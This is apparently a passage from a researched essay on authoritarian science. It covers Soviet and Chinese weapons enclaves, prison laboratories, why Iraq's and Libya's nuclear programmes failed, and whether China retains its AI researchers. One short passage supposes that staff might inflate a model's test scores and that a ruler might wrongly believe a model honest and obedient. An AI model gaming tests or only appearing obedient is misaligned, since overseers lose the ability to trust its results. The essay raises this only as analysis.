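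According to physicists' folklore, Beria asked Kurchatov whether the Soviet Union should reject relativity and quantum mechanics as idealist theories. Kurchatov answered that the bomb depended on both. Beria told Stalin, who cancelled a planned physics conference. The American Spectator quotes Stalin as saying of the physicists, "Leave them in peace", and in the best-known version he added that he could always shoot them later.

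Holloway accepts that Kurchatov's intervention saved the physicists. Kojevnikov searched the archives and found no document that supports this claim. He also thinks it is implausible, because Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb and had little influence, and because nobody could safely tell a Soviet leader that correct philosophy might harm correct physics.

The surviving records describe a more mundane process. In April the minister of higher education proposed a new date, 10 May. The head of the party's propaganda department forwarded the proposal with a note saying that the conference was badly prepared and should be postponed, but he gave no new date. The party's Secretariat approved his wording, apparently without much thought, and so the conference was never held. Kojevnikov suspects that Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, quietly arranged this. Vavilov seems to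 have been in the room that day on other business.

A private conversation between Stalin and Beria might have left no record, so the missing document does not settle the question. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) also connects the physicists' long defence of their theories with the history of Soviet nuclear weapons. But Kojevnikov's account fits the known documents better, and it makes the dispute one over who ran Soviet physics. The conference's draft resolution would have changed that, but it did not ban any theory.

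Working on the bomb did give people some protection. Kojevnikov finds that the speakers left physicists on the project alone. This can't have been a strict rule, though, because the draft resolution criticised Lev Landau, whose group did calculations for the bomb. The rest of Soviet physics seems to have survived because of its military importance, skilled administrators and luck. A ruler who wants an enclave can probably protect a list of named people, but protecting the whole field they came from is harder.

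### Prison laboratories

The Soviet secret police began putting engineers to work in prison around 1930. According to Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki*, the Bolsheviks distrusted specialists educated before the revolution but needed their experience, so the police accused them of sabotage and made them work on weapons and industrial problems as prisoners.

Police made later arrests without such a plan. They forced a confession out of a specialist and sent him to a camp or prison. Officials who needed engineers then looked for them among the prisoners and moved them to a guarded design bureau. The prisoners there slept in real beds, ate properly and had a technical library. Officials could release a prisoner early if his project succeeded, and could send one who refused to work back to a camp, where he might die.

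Andrei Tupolev, the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer, was arrested in October 1937. In prison he had to list the colleagues he needed, and the police collected many of them from the camps. His team designed a fast bomber, later called the Tu-2, which first flew in January 1941. The government freed him that July, soon after Germany invaded. Vladimir Petlyakov, who worked in the same prison organisation, designed the Pe-2, and factories built more than 11,000 of them.

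Sergei Korolev's case shows more clearly the harm the arrests did. In 1938 he was developing a rocket-powered glider at the Soviet rocket institute. The police had already arrested and shot the institute's director and chief engineer. They arrested Korolev in June and sent him to a gold mine in the far northeast, where he nearly died. Colleagues finished the glider, which flew under rocket power in February 1940. Korolev was moved to Tupolev's bureau that year and later to a prison bureau that made rocket engines for aircraft. He was freed in 1944.

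By then Germany had built the V-2. Korolev went to Germany after the war to study it, and the Soviet missile programme began by making copies. Over the next decade he led the team that built the first intercontinental missile, and in October 1957 that missile put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The Soviet Union did this before the United States, even though its police had spent years destroying its early lead in rocketry.

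The historian Asif Siddiqi treats the sharashkas as part of the wider history of Soviet specialists, not as an oddity of the camp system. His view helps explain why people could move so easily between prison bureaux and ordinary ones, since a free designer in a closed city also worked behind a fence, for one customer, on a task officials had chosen.

Forced work produced aircraft, engines, explosives and secure telephones. Most of these improved on existing technology and had specifications that an officer could check. The largest achievements, the bomb and Sputnik, came mainly from people who were officially free and had much more authority over their work. Tupolev was already a leading designer before his arrest, so the bombers his team built in prison do not show that prison made them productive. We also hear far more about engineers who survived than about those who died before anyone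 noticed that they were useful.

Some prisoners withheld effort. Alexander Solzhenitsyn worked on speech encryption at a sharashka, or prison laboratory, near Moscow and was sent to a labour camp in 1950 after losing his place there. His novel *In the First Circle* describes prisoners arguing about whether to help the state that had locked them up. But most prisoners seem to have worked hard. They wanted to be released, many wanted to defeat Germany, and engineering was one of their few pleasures.

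Laboratory B, a prison laboratory in the Urals, studied the effects of radiation for the atomic project. Its head of radiation biology was Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, a well-known geneticist whom the police had brought from a camp, starving and almost blind. He could study heredity there while Lysenko's followers controlled biology everywhere else, because his work was secret and useful to the bomb project.

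### China's bomb, missiles and satellite

Mao's government had an early advantage because few leading scientists followed the defeated Nationalists to Taiwan when the Communists won the civil war in 1949. Wang (2010), in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, attributes the scientists' choice mostly to nationalism. They wanted to make China strong, despised the Nationalists' corruption, and hoped that a stable government would pay for research.

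About 2,000 more scientists came back from abroad between 1949 and 1956. China badly needed their skills because it had very few physicists. The United States helped without meaning to. After the Korean War broke out, it forbade about 5,000 Chinese students to go home and treated some Chinese scientists as possible spies.

The most important of these scientists was Qian Xuesen, an expert on rockets and high-speed flight at the California Institute of Technology. He had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and in 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. In 1950 the US government accused him of having been a Communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials arrested him and held him for about two weeks. He then spent five years under surveillance, unable to do secret work or leave the country. He sailed for China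 in September 1955, after negotiations in which China released captured Americans.

Dan Kimball, a former US Navy secretary, later called driving Qian out the stupidest thing the country had ever done. Wang finds that Qian's return to China was a major reason the country started a missile programme. Qian became the programme's chief architect. Political fears in a democracy drove him to a closed country, whereas the retention argument assumes that repression drives experts from closed countries to open ones.

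Mao decided to build a bomb in January 1955, after the United States made nuclear threats and the Soviet Union refused to help. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to send a sample bomb, but it withdrew the offer in 1959 and recalled its advisers the next year. China moved its best physicists to the project. Wang Ganchang, who had studied in Berlin under Lise Meitner, a co-discoverer of nuclear fission, worked under a false name for 17 years. By 1966 nearly half of the scientists and engineers in the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked in institutes under the academy's bureau for nuclear, rocket and satellite projects.

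In China, political campaigns kept interrupting the work. In 1957 the Chinese Academy of Sciences branded 167 of its scientists "rightists", which could mean years of forced labour. Staff at the main nuclear institute suffered somewhat less than others. In 1961 Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programmes, discovered that local party committees distrusted the scientists and were sending them to work in the fields. "If you ask them to do the work you have to trust them," he told one committee. He drafted rules guaranteeing scientists five days of research in a six-day working week. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964.

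The Cultural Revolution tested this protection. To shield the institutes working on these projects, Premier Zhou Enlai and Nie took them out of the academy and put them under military control. Mao also approved an instruction to take "special care" of scientists who had made contributions, according to a CIA paper, *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution*. The programmes continued, and China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970.

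But this protection was incomplete. In June 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist with a British doctorate who directed research on materials for missiles and spacecraft. Zhou then put several hundred key specialists under armed guard. Zhao Jiuzhang, the geophysicist who had led the early satellite work, also died that year as a result of persecution. The CIA received reports that five scientists, three of them connected with the nuclear programme, had been arrested for treason, but it had no good way to confirm them. Even Nie was attacked for trusting experts too much and had to write self-criticisms to Mao.

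Wang concludes that the demand for "hard" results often reduced political interference with China's weapons projects, as it had in the Soviet Union. He also thinks Chinese scientists were persecuted more than Soviet ones. Part of his explanation is that every scientist in China worked for the government, so a physicist whom the party rejected had no other employer to turn to. By contrast, professors at the University of California who refused to sign an anti-Communist oath in the 1950s could find jobs at other universities.

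China's success therefore depended on a few powerful men willing to defend the scientists, and on Mao continuing to want the weapons. If Zhou had lost power in 1968, the enclave might have collapsed.

### What enclaves cost later

Enclaves depend on scientists trained at more open institutions. Many of China's leading weapons scientists had studied in Britain, France, Germany or the United States before 1950. The bomb programme could manage with them when the Cultural Revolution closed the universities, but nobody was training their successors. An enclave may therefore seem to work well for a decade while it loses scientists it can't replace.

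A weapons program run this way also takes people and money from the rest of the economy. China built its bomb during and after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Secret results also do not easily reach civilian industry. Soviet factories remained poor at making ordinary goods even while Soviet engineers built excellent rockets.

Enclave scientists may also lend their authority to bad policies. In 1958, when officials were claiming impossible harvests, Qian Xuesen wrote in a newspaper that fields received enough sunlight, in theory, to yield many times more than they did. Critics have accused him of helping to make the officials' claims respectable. Qian was a rocket scientist who knew little about growing rice, but a regime that honours a few experts so highly makes it hard for anyone to contradict them.

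The most worrying risk for a ruler is that protected experts may become independent. Holloway describes Soviet physicists as having unusual intellectual freedom. In the 1950s, leading physicists used their position to campaign for genetics, and Kurchatov's institute let geneticists work there under the cover of radiation research.

Sakharov went much further. He had joined the hydrogen bomb project in 1948, believing that the Soviet Union needed the weapon, and the government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour three times. By the late 1950s he was worried about deaths from nuclear test fallout. In 1961 he asked Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him in front of other officials to leave politics to politicians. In 1964 he spoke at the Academy of Sciences against one of Lysenko's allies and helped block the man's election.

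In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. After it circulated secretly and was published abroad, the government removed him from weapons work. He became the country's best-known dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In 1980, after he criticised the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities exiled him to the closed city of Gorky, where he stayed until Gorbachev let him return in 1986. The authorities had honoured him so publicly that they could not easily dismiss him as a traitor or a failure, and they never let him emigrate because he knew too many secrets.

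Sakharov's dissent came too late to stop the weapon, though. The Soviet Union had its hydrogen bomb by 1955, and other physicists continued his work. He was the most famous scientist to turn against the Soviet state, but he did so after helping to build its bomb, so his case gives little reason to hope that AI researchers will restrain a dictator.

### When enclaves work, and whether AI fits

Four conditions seem to have helped both countries: they knew their goal could be reached, their rulers could check the results, and their scientists had few other employers and could not leave. These conditions are drawn from two successes, so they may not be enough on their own. The political scientist Jacques Hymans has argued that many other dictators' nuclear programmes failed because of how the dictators managed them.

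After Hiroshima, Soviet officials knew that an atomic bomb was possible. An official American report published that August described the main methods in general terms. AI developers who are trying to catch up have a similar advantage, because anyone can see what the leading models do. But they know less about how to build such models, and the leading models keep improving. A bomb from 1949 could still destroy a city in 1959, but a regime that took ten years to match today's best model would have one that was ten years out of date. Sputnik and the hydrogen bomb suggest that enclaves can sometimes keep up with rivals as a technology advances, or even lead them, when the engineering goal is clear.

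Stalin needed no scientific training to tell whether a bomb had exploded, so he did not have to trust the physicists' theories, and they did not have to convince him that the theories were good Marxism. Some AI results are almost as easy to check, such as whether a drone hits its target. Test scores are less reliable, because frightened staff could train a model on the test questions and report high scores. It is harder still to check whether a model gives honest advice or will stay obedient in untested situations. An enclave might therefore produce a capable system that its ruler wrongly believes to be safe.

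Soviet and Chinese scientists had only one employer, the state, which gave officials great power over them. A physicist who disliked the weapons programme could not take his skills to a rival company. In most countries, AI researchers are in a much stronger position because private companies bid against each other for them. A government could reduce this competition by nationalising AI laboratories or forbidding staff to change jobs, but it might then lose some of the rivalry between companies that has driven progress in AI.

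A state can still stop its researchers from leaving, and China already limits travel by some AI staff. This would work less well for a country whose best researchers already live abroad. The Soviet Union had trained most of its physicists at home before it needed them for the bomb, but China needed its emigrants to return. Many did because they believed in the new state and did not yet know how it would treat them. Researchers deciding today whether to go home can read about returnees such as Yao Tongbin, a missile scientist who was beaten to death in 1968 during the Cultural Revolution.

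An isolated regime would also find the industrial side of advanced AI harder than the Soviet Union found that of the atomic bomb. The Soviet project was short of uranium at first, and Beria solved this by using prisoners to mine it. Forced labour can dig up ore and pour concrete, but it cannot make advanced AI chips, which require thousands of precise steps and machines that very few companies know how to build.

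## Why dictators' nuclear programmes have so often failed

Unlike Stalin and Mao, Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya failed to get the nuclear weapons they wanted. Their failures are useful evidence about the part of the retention argument that is hardest to test, which concerns experts who stay but do poor work. Iraq's programme grew during the 1980s but had achieved almost nothing by the end, and this was not because its scientists had fled.

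### Hymans's theory

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that the speed of a nuclear programme depends on politics as well as technology, though analysts usually treat it as a technical matter. His reason is that getting thousands of people to work carefully for years is even harder than keeping centrifuges spinning. In a published exchange with reviewers, McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), he says that good management requires leaders to give scientists ample resources, let them control their own work, and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride.

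Hymans takes two types of state from the sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, strong institutions deter politicians from overruling experts on technical questions. Such a state need not be free, and Hymans finds the same professional autonomy in the Soviet bomb project as in the American, British and French ones. In a neo-patrimonial state such as Saddam's Iraq, nothing stops the ruler from interfering. Hymans writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the bureaucracy practically expects interference, and that a ruler who badly wants the bomb is likely to interfere more.

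This can ruin a project even if nobody leaves. Suppose a ruler wants a bomb in three years and the honest estimate is ten. A scientist who says ten looks disloyal, so the money goes to one who promises three and then has to hide his delays. His staff learn to care more about good reports than good experiments. Hymans told The Diplomat, in Keck's *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, that this happened in Iraq, where scientists split into warring factions and cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it.

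### Seventeen projects

Hymans counts 17 countries that made a firm decision to build a nuclear explosive. The seven that began before 1970 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India) all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea had succeeded when he wrote, taking about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria had failed. Iran had been trying for about 25 years, and the outcome was still open.

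The fall in the success rate is more convincing than the rise in the average time, which is based on three very different cases. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

Most of the list comes from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. A project starts when leaders decide to pursue the bomb and ends with the first successful test, the first usable weapon if there was no test, or the decision to give up. Hymans made four changes. He removed Argentina because his research found that it never had a weapons project, and added Syria, whose suspected reactor Israel bombed in 2007. He counted Yugoslavia because President Josip Broz Tito ordered a weapons project in 1974, although Singh and Way thought the country had only explored the idea. He also dated North Korea's success to 2009 because its 2006 test failed. These changes add two failures and remove one, so they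 help his case only slightly.

A bigger problem is that the list leaves out countries that only explored the idea, including Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. Counting them would end the perfect record before 1970. Hymans suspects that Singh and Way demoted Yugoslavia because its project failed. If researchers have also demoted early projects because they failed, the list exaggerates early projects' success rate. Hymans admits that all such lists are unreliable, but says the other lists show the same trend.

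### Rival explanations

Technology should have made later projects faster. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even relatively unindustrialised countries would find it fairly easy to make bombs. Nearly all the countries that started weapons projects from 1970 onwards had already run a research reactor for years, unlike the first nuclear powers.

Hymans also doubts that the choice of bomb material explains much. Excluding the United States, which used both, six countries first succeeded with plutonium and three with highly enriched uranium, which is processed to contain more of the rare, easily split kind of uranium. He doesn't think the failures came from rulers who weren't serious, either. Several French prime ministers tried to ignore the 1954 decision to build a bomb, but France tested one within six years.

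The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, just as the record of nuclear programmes began to worsen. Hymans attributes only part of this decline to the treaty, because its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, did not know about Iraq's weapons project until the end of the 1991 Gulf War. Hymans told Keck that export controls had made a difference in recent years, but he thought they mattered less than management.

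His argument that money doesn't explain the failures is weaker. He points out that the countries that failed had higher incomes per head when they started than the countries that succeeded, but income per head is a poor guide to what each spent on its project. He puts Iraq's spending at about $1 billion. The Manhattan Project cost twice that in 1940s dollars, which were worth far more.

### Iraq

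Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo and the main historian of what followed, used Iraqi documents and interviewed scientists. *Revisiting Osirak* finds that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult method.

The programme then grew quickly. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) repeats an estimate by the political scientist Dan Reiter that it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The $10 billion is ten times Hymans's figure, so neither spending figure is very reliable. Hymans agrees that the Israeli attack at first made the scientists eager to build a bomb.

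The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar led the scientific work. His main method separated the two kinds of uranium with magnets. A magnetic field bends the paths of lighter charged uranium atoms more sharply than those of heavier ones, so a well-placed collector can catch them. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War.

In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By April 1987 Jafar knew they would miss the deadline, and he told Iraq's atomic energy commission at a meeting that Braut-Hegghammer (2016) describes. The magnets were still not giving reliable results in trials, and funding them had led the programme to neglect other methods. One commissioner immediately asked whether anyone would tell Saddam, but nobody did. The discussion lasted for hours, and senior participants later called it the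 most stressful meeting of the programme.

The scientists reorganised the programme but still hid the bad news, as Braut-Hegghammer recounts in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, but Saddam put its head, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, in charge of the nuclear programme. Kamil was notoriously brutal to his staff. He threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, though he never carried out the threat. He also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere.

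Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and started a crash programme to make a single bomb from uranium that France and Russia had supplied years earlier. Kamil told Saddam that autumn that they were close to success, which was false. After nearly a decade of work, Iraq had enriched only tiny amounts of uranium, none of it to a high level. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector whom Hymans quotes, called the programme "a spectacular failure".

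Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, because the programme had begun to make progress after its reorganisation. Hymans thinks the programme was nowhere near a breakthrough. He says Saddam seemed to have given up on his scientists, because the regime made its top nuclear workers stay in their buildings as human shields during the war.

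Hymans has the better evidence about what Iraq had achieved by 1991, but we can't infer from it what the project would have achieved later. In his own data, Iraq's project had run for about nine years when the war stopped it, and Pakistan needed twice as long. So Iraq's experience is strong evidence that fear and false reports slow a project down, but weaker evidence that they would have kept Saddam from ever getting a bomb.

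### Libya

Gaddafi sought nuclear weapons from 1970 until late 2003, when he gave up the programme in a deal with the United States and Britain. Libya never came close to building one. It had too few scientists and engineers, and some of them often did not come to work. The regime couldn't dismiss them because it had nobody to replace them. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt and apparently won better conditions.

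Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without producing any. War on the Rocks describes telephones and photocopiers that didn't work and laboratory equipment that nobody could repair. Sand clogged the pipes of a Soviet-supplied research reactor because the staff could not filter its cooling water.

Libya then turned to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a smuggling network. He sold it a complete set of equipment for an enrichment plant and gave it drawings of a bomb. When IAEA inspectors came to remove the equipment, much of it was still in its original crates.

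Some of Gaddafi's senior officials seem not to have known how badly the programme was going. The programme's last head and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both said in interviews that Libya had been about five years from a bomb in 2003. Braut-Hegghammer, who describes the interviews in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, calls this clearly unrealistic. Other officials told her that Libya had not had much of a programme.

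### Meddling or weakness?

Hymans argues that these programmes fail mainly because rulers interfere too much. Braut-Hegghammer, however, finds that Saddam and Gaddafi left scientists to run the Iraqi and Libyan programmes most of the time, and that the scientists sometimes did not know what they were supposed to do. Iraqi scientists joked that they were working on "unclear physics", which became the title of her book.

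In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi failed to build nuclear weapons because they had weakened their own states to stay in power. Saddam split Iraq's government into competing agencies, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions. Neither had a ministry that could plan a complicated project, check its results and tell him the truth. Both realised that their scientists were reporting selectively and tried to impose more controls, with mixed results.

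The two accounts differ on whether a dictator helps a nuclear programme by caring more about the bomb. Hymans expects his enthusiasm to harm the programme unless institutions restrain him. But at a seminar reported by VCDNP (2017), a research centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq and Libya failed mainly because neither ruler made the bomb his top priority. She added that a personal dictator can succeed only if he has a robust state.

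Her account fits Iraq's early years better than Hymans's does. Jafar was hiding failures from Saddam before Kamil took over, so the damage can't have come mainly from Saddam's orders about how to do the work. But Saddam did make honesty dangerous, so that part of Hymans's theory still holds. Her account fits Libya even better. Libya had too few scientists, and many didn't come to work, so its ruler's meddling can hardly have ruined their professionalism. She also says some equipment stayed unopened because the staff feared Libya's fluctuating electricity supply would break it.

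### The reviewers' objections

The reviewers in McAllister and colleagues' roundtable praised the book, but two doubted that it had proved its case. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union and China were neo-patrimonial when they built their bombs. The Soviet project was the second fastest in history. The United States, which had the fastest, scored lower than Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity Hymans used.

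Hymans replied that "institutions are not destiny". States lie on a spectrum between his two types and can move along it, and an exceptional manager can overcome a bad system. He thinks China's project did well while officials around Liu Shaoqi, who favoured orderly administration, could restrain Mao, and while Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists. This is a reasonable reading of China's history, but it makes the theory harder to test. If any dictatorship's success is taken as proof that someone protected its scientists, only a study of a project from the inside could prove Hymans wrong.

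Hymans also tested his theory statistically and reported a correlation of -0.57 between government capacity and project efficiency. The figure is presumably negative because he scored projects by how long they took, and more capable governments tended to finish sooner. He corrected the figure after the book printed 0.77, and he calls the index very crude.

Gaurav Kampani criticised Hymans's account of Iraq, arguing that Saddam left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and that Jafar caused many of the problems himself. Jafar rejected a proven American design for the separation equipment and kept his teams from sharing information. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and had weak industry. Kampani asked why Iraq had succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons if its way of governing was the problem. Hymans agreed that researchers should compare technologies within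 a country, but did not explain why Iraq's nuclear programme fared worse. The obvious explanation is that enriching uranium is harder, in which case technical difficulty matters more than Hymans allows.

Fuhrmann also thought Hymans had dismissed the rival explanations too quickly. The pressure of a world war surely helps explain the speed of the Manhattan Project, and Brazil may have slowed its programme because it felt safer. Hymans answered that there was little research on these questions for him to argue with.

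Outside pressure probably slowed these programmes more than Hymans's argument about the treaty suggests. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme, but the Israeli attack had already pushed Iraq towards a slower method. Saddam's rule against foreign help delayed the programme further, and the programme improved once Kamil broke the rule. Controls can therefore delay a programme even if inspectors never find it.

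### Yugoslavia and Argentina

Yugoslavia best fits the retention argument. From the 1950s, many of its scientists trained in Western laboratories under programmes for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, where they made friends and learned that they could have better careers abroad. Thousands of scientists and engineers left, including several Tito had first relied on for his nuclear plans. Some who stayed, such as the physicist Ivan Supek, opposed a bomb. When Tito ordered one in 1974, he no longer had the people to build it.

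Kampani accepts that the brain drain stopped the project but doubts that Tito's style of rule did much to cause it. He also says it is hard to know whether the scientists left for the sake of their profession or for better pay. Either way, Yugoslavia let them leave, which Stalin would not have done.

A ruler can badly misjudge an expert, as President Juan Perón did in Argentina, although the country had no weapons project. In the late 1940s Perón gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter a laboratory on a remote island to produce energy from controlled nuclear fusion. Richter had published no peer-reviewed work. A few years later he misread his own experiment and reported success, which Perón announced to the world. Argentina's leading physicists could have warned Perón, but he had alienated them by supporting Richter.

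### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan and North Korea make Hymans's theory less reassuring, because both built the bomb despite being poor and, by his classification, neo-patrimonial. He claims only that such states usually take much longer and fail more often, so he can count both as slow successes.

Pakistan's success also depended on Khan's return from the Netherlands, where he had worked for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took its secrets home with him. Yugoslavia sent many more people abroad, but they did not come back. Contact with foreign laboratories can therefore help or hurt a dictator, depending on who returns.

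Hymans underestimated North Korea. He told Keck in 2012 that it had shown only "a bare minimum" ability to set off a nuclear explosion. In the roundtable, he and the reviewer Michael Chase doubted that North Korea or Pakistan would soon improve their arsenals much. But North Korea tested four more devices between 2013 and 2017, the last of them far more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and in 2017 it also tested intercontinental missiles. Bad management may have delayed the programme by 20 years, but it did not stop the regime from getting the weapons it wanted.

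### How much of this applies to AI?

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer wrote about nuclear weapons, so applying their work to AI is a matter of judgement. Their work applies best to a personal dictator who orders one secret project to build a frontier model. If engineers discover halfway through a long training run that a data error has spoiled the model, one of them has to report it and ask to start again. In a laboratory like Jafar's, they would have good reason to let the run finish and choose a test that makes the model look good.

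Unlike Iraq's physicists, AI developers can test most ideas on small models first, and many of these experiments take only days. A team can therefore find and fix many mistakes before a ruler hears of them. But small experiments don't reveal every problem with a large model, and a ruler is most likely to care about the decision to start the most expensive run.

Competing companies are much less exposed to this problem. A company can hide a model's failure from its government, but it still has to sell the model to customers, who can compare it with a rival's. Officials therefore don't have to decide which scientist is telling the truth. An authoritarian state with several strong AI companies can avoid much of what went wrong in Iraq, as long as it doesn't interfere with them. Merging them into one national project under a loyal relative of the leader would recreate the problem.

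Hymans's reassurance about smuggled equipment applies poorly to AI. Khan sold Libya parts that skilled people still had to assemble and run, whereas a copied set of model weights is a finished product. Running it would not require people who could train such a model, though it would still take a steady electricity supply and a few competent engineers, which Gaddafi's laboratories did not have.

For China, the theory suggests watching whether party officials start to choose technical methods and set completion dates inside AI laboratories.

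## Whether authoritarian states keep their AI researchers today

China is the strongest counterexample to the retention argument. It is a one-party state with heavy censorship, and more top AI researchers now work there than in any other country. Ten years ago, most of China's best AI graduates went abroad and stayed there.

### Where Chinese researchers train and work

Most estimates of where top AI researchers live are based on NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. Analysts sample its authors and look up where each one studied and where they work now. They use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where the person comes from.

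Older figures fit the argument that authoritarian states struggle to keep their AI researchers. The now-closed think tank MacroPolo (2019) estimated that NeurIPS had accepted work by about 2,800 Chinese researchers over the previous decade, and that about three-quarters of them worked outside China, mostly in the United States. According to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years.

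China now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, as The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports. For that article, The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers from the December 2025 conference. The table combines its results with the earlier figures, some of which come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

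| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Of those, now working in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |

About half of all authors in 2025 were Chinese graduates, and 68% of those graduates worked in China. They made up about 34% of all authors, which is nearly all of China's 37% share. China has therefore become good at keeping its own researchers but still attracts few foreigners.

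More of those who leave now come back, too. The share of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Recent returnees told The Economist that they came home for jobs, interesting work and their families, although some thought America still had the better research environment. The government encourages returns through programmes such as the Qiming Plan, which offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing.

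But the Chinese researchers already settled in America have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 Chinese-origin authors in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This fits the other figures because China has gained mainly from young people who never left. The ten who returned also mattered more than their number suggests, since one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

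Data from NeurIPS papers probably overstate China's strength, because Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best researchers in America work for companies that publish little. But other publication data show the same trend. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that authors based in China led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double their share in 2020. Over the same period, the share of papers that Chinese and American researchers wrote together fell.

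### Who built DeepSeek

The team behind DeepSeek's R1, the model that surprised American companies in January 2025, had a more mixed background than many accounts suggest. Commentators soon described the model as the work of people who had never left China, and Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* calls its makers "a team entirely educated in China".

In April 2025, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, added two more papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. They could establish where 271 of these people had worked or studied, and 145 of those 271 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

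That leaves nearly half with some foreign experience, and the share is higher among the most important contributors. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten had never had an affiliation outside China. The Economist says none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree, which is consistent with these figures because a researcher can spend a year at a foreign laboratory without taking a degree there.

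In the original study, 24% of the contributors had ties to the United States, and most of those (63%) had spent only one year there. But the 80 people in the updated study who had at some point had an American affiliation were the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. DeepSeek seems to have relied on a large home-trained staff and a smaller group who had learned some of their methods abroad. An isolated country would have the home-trained staff but not the smaller group.

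Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This figure is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers come home, because everyone in the study had worked on a DeepSeek paper. A Chinese researcher who moved to California in 2015 and joined Google would not appear in the study. The NeurIPS samples are much better evidence because they include people wherever they work.

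The study does show that a Chinese company can staff a leading laboratory without winning back many emigrants. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, compared the original group with the 265 people credited on the technical report for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median OpenAI author had 338. OpenAI's average was far higher, at 4,403, because a few of its researchers were extremely well known. Citations are a poor measure of engineering skill, but the typical members of the two teams do not look very different.

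### Travel limits

The Chinese government does not seem confident that its AI researchers will stay. In March 2025, it reportedly advised AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). By May 2026, some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

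China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but it had rarely restricted people at private firms. Officials choose whom to restrict by how important they think each person is to the country, not only by rank or employer. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list.

China tightened its travel limits again in September 2026. On the 15th, new rules allowed the authorities to stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's "industrial or technological" security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips.

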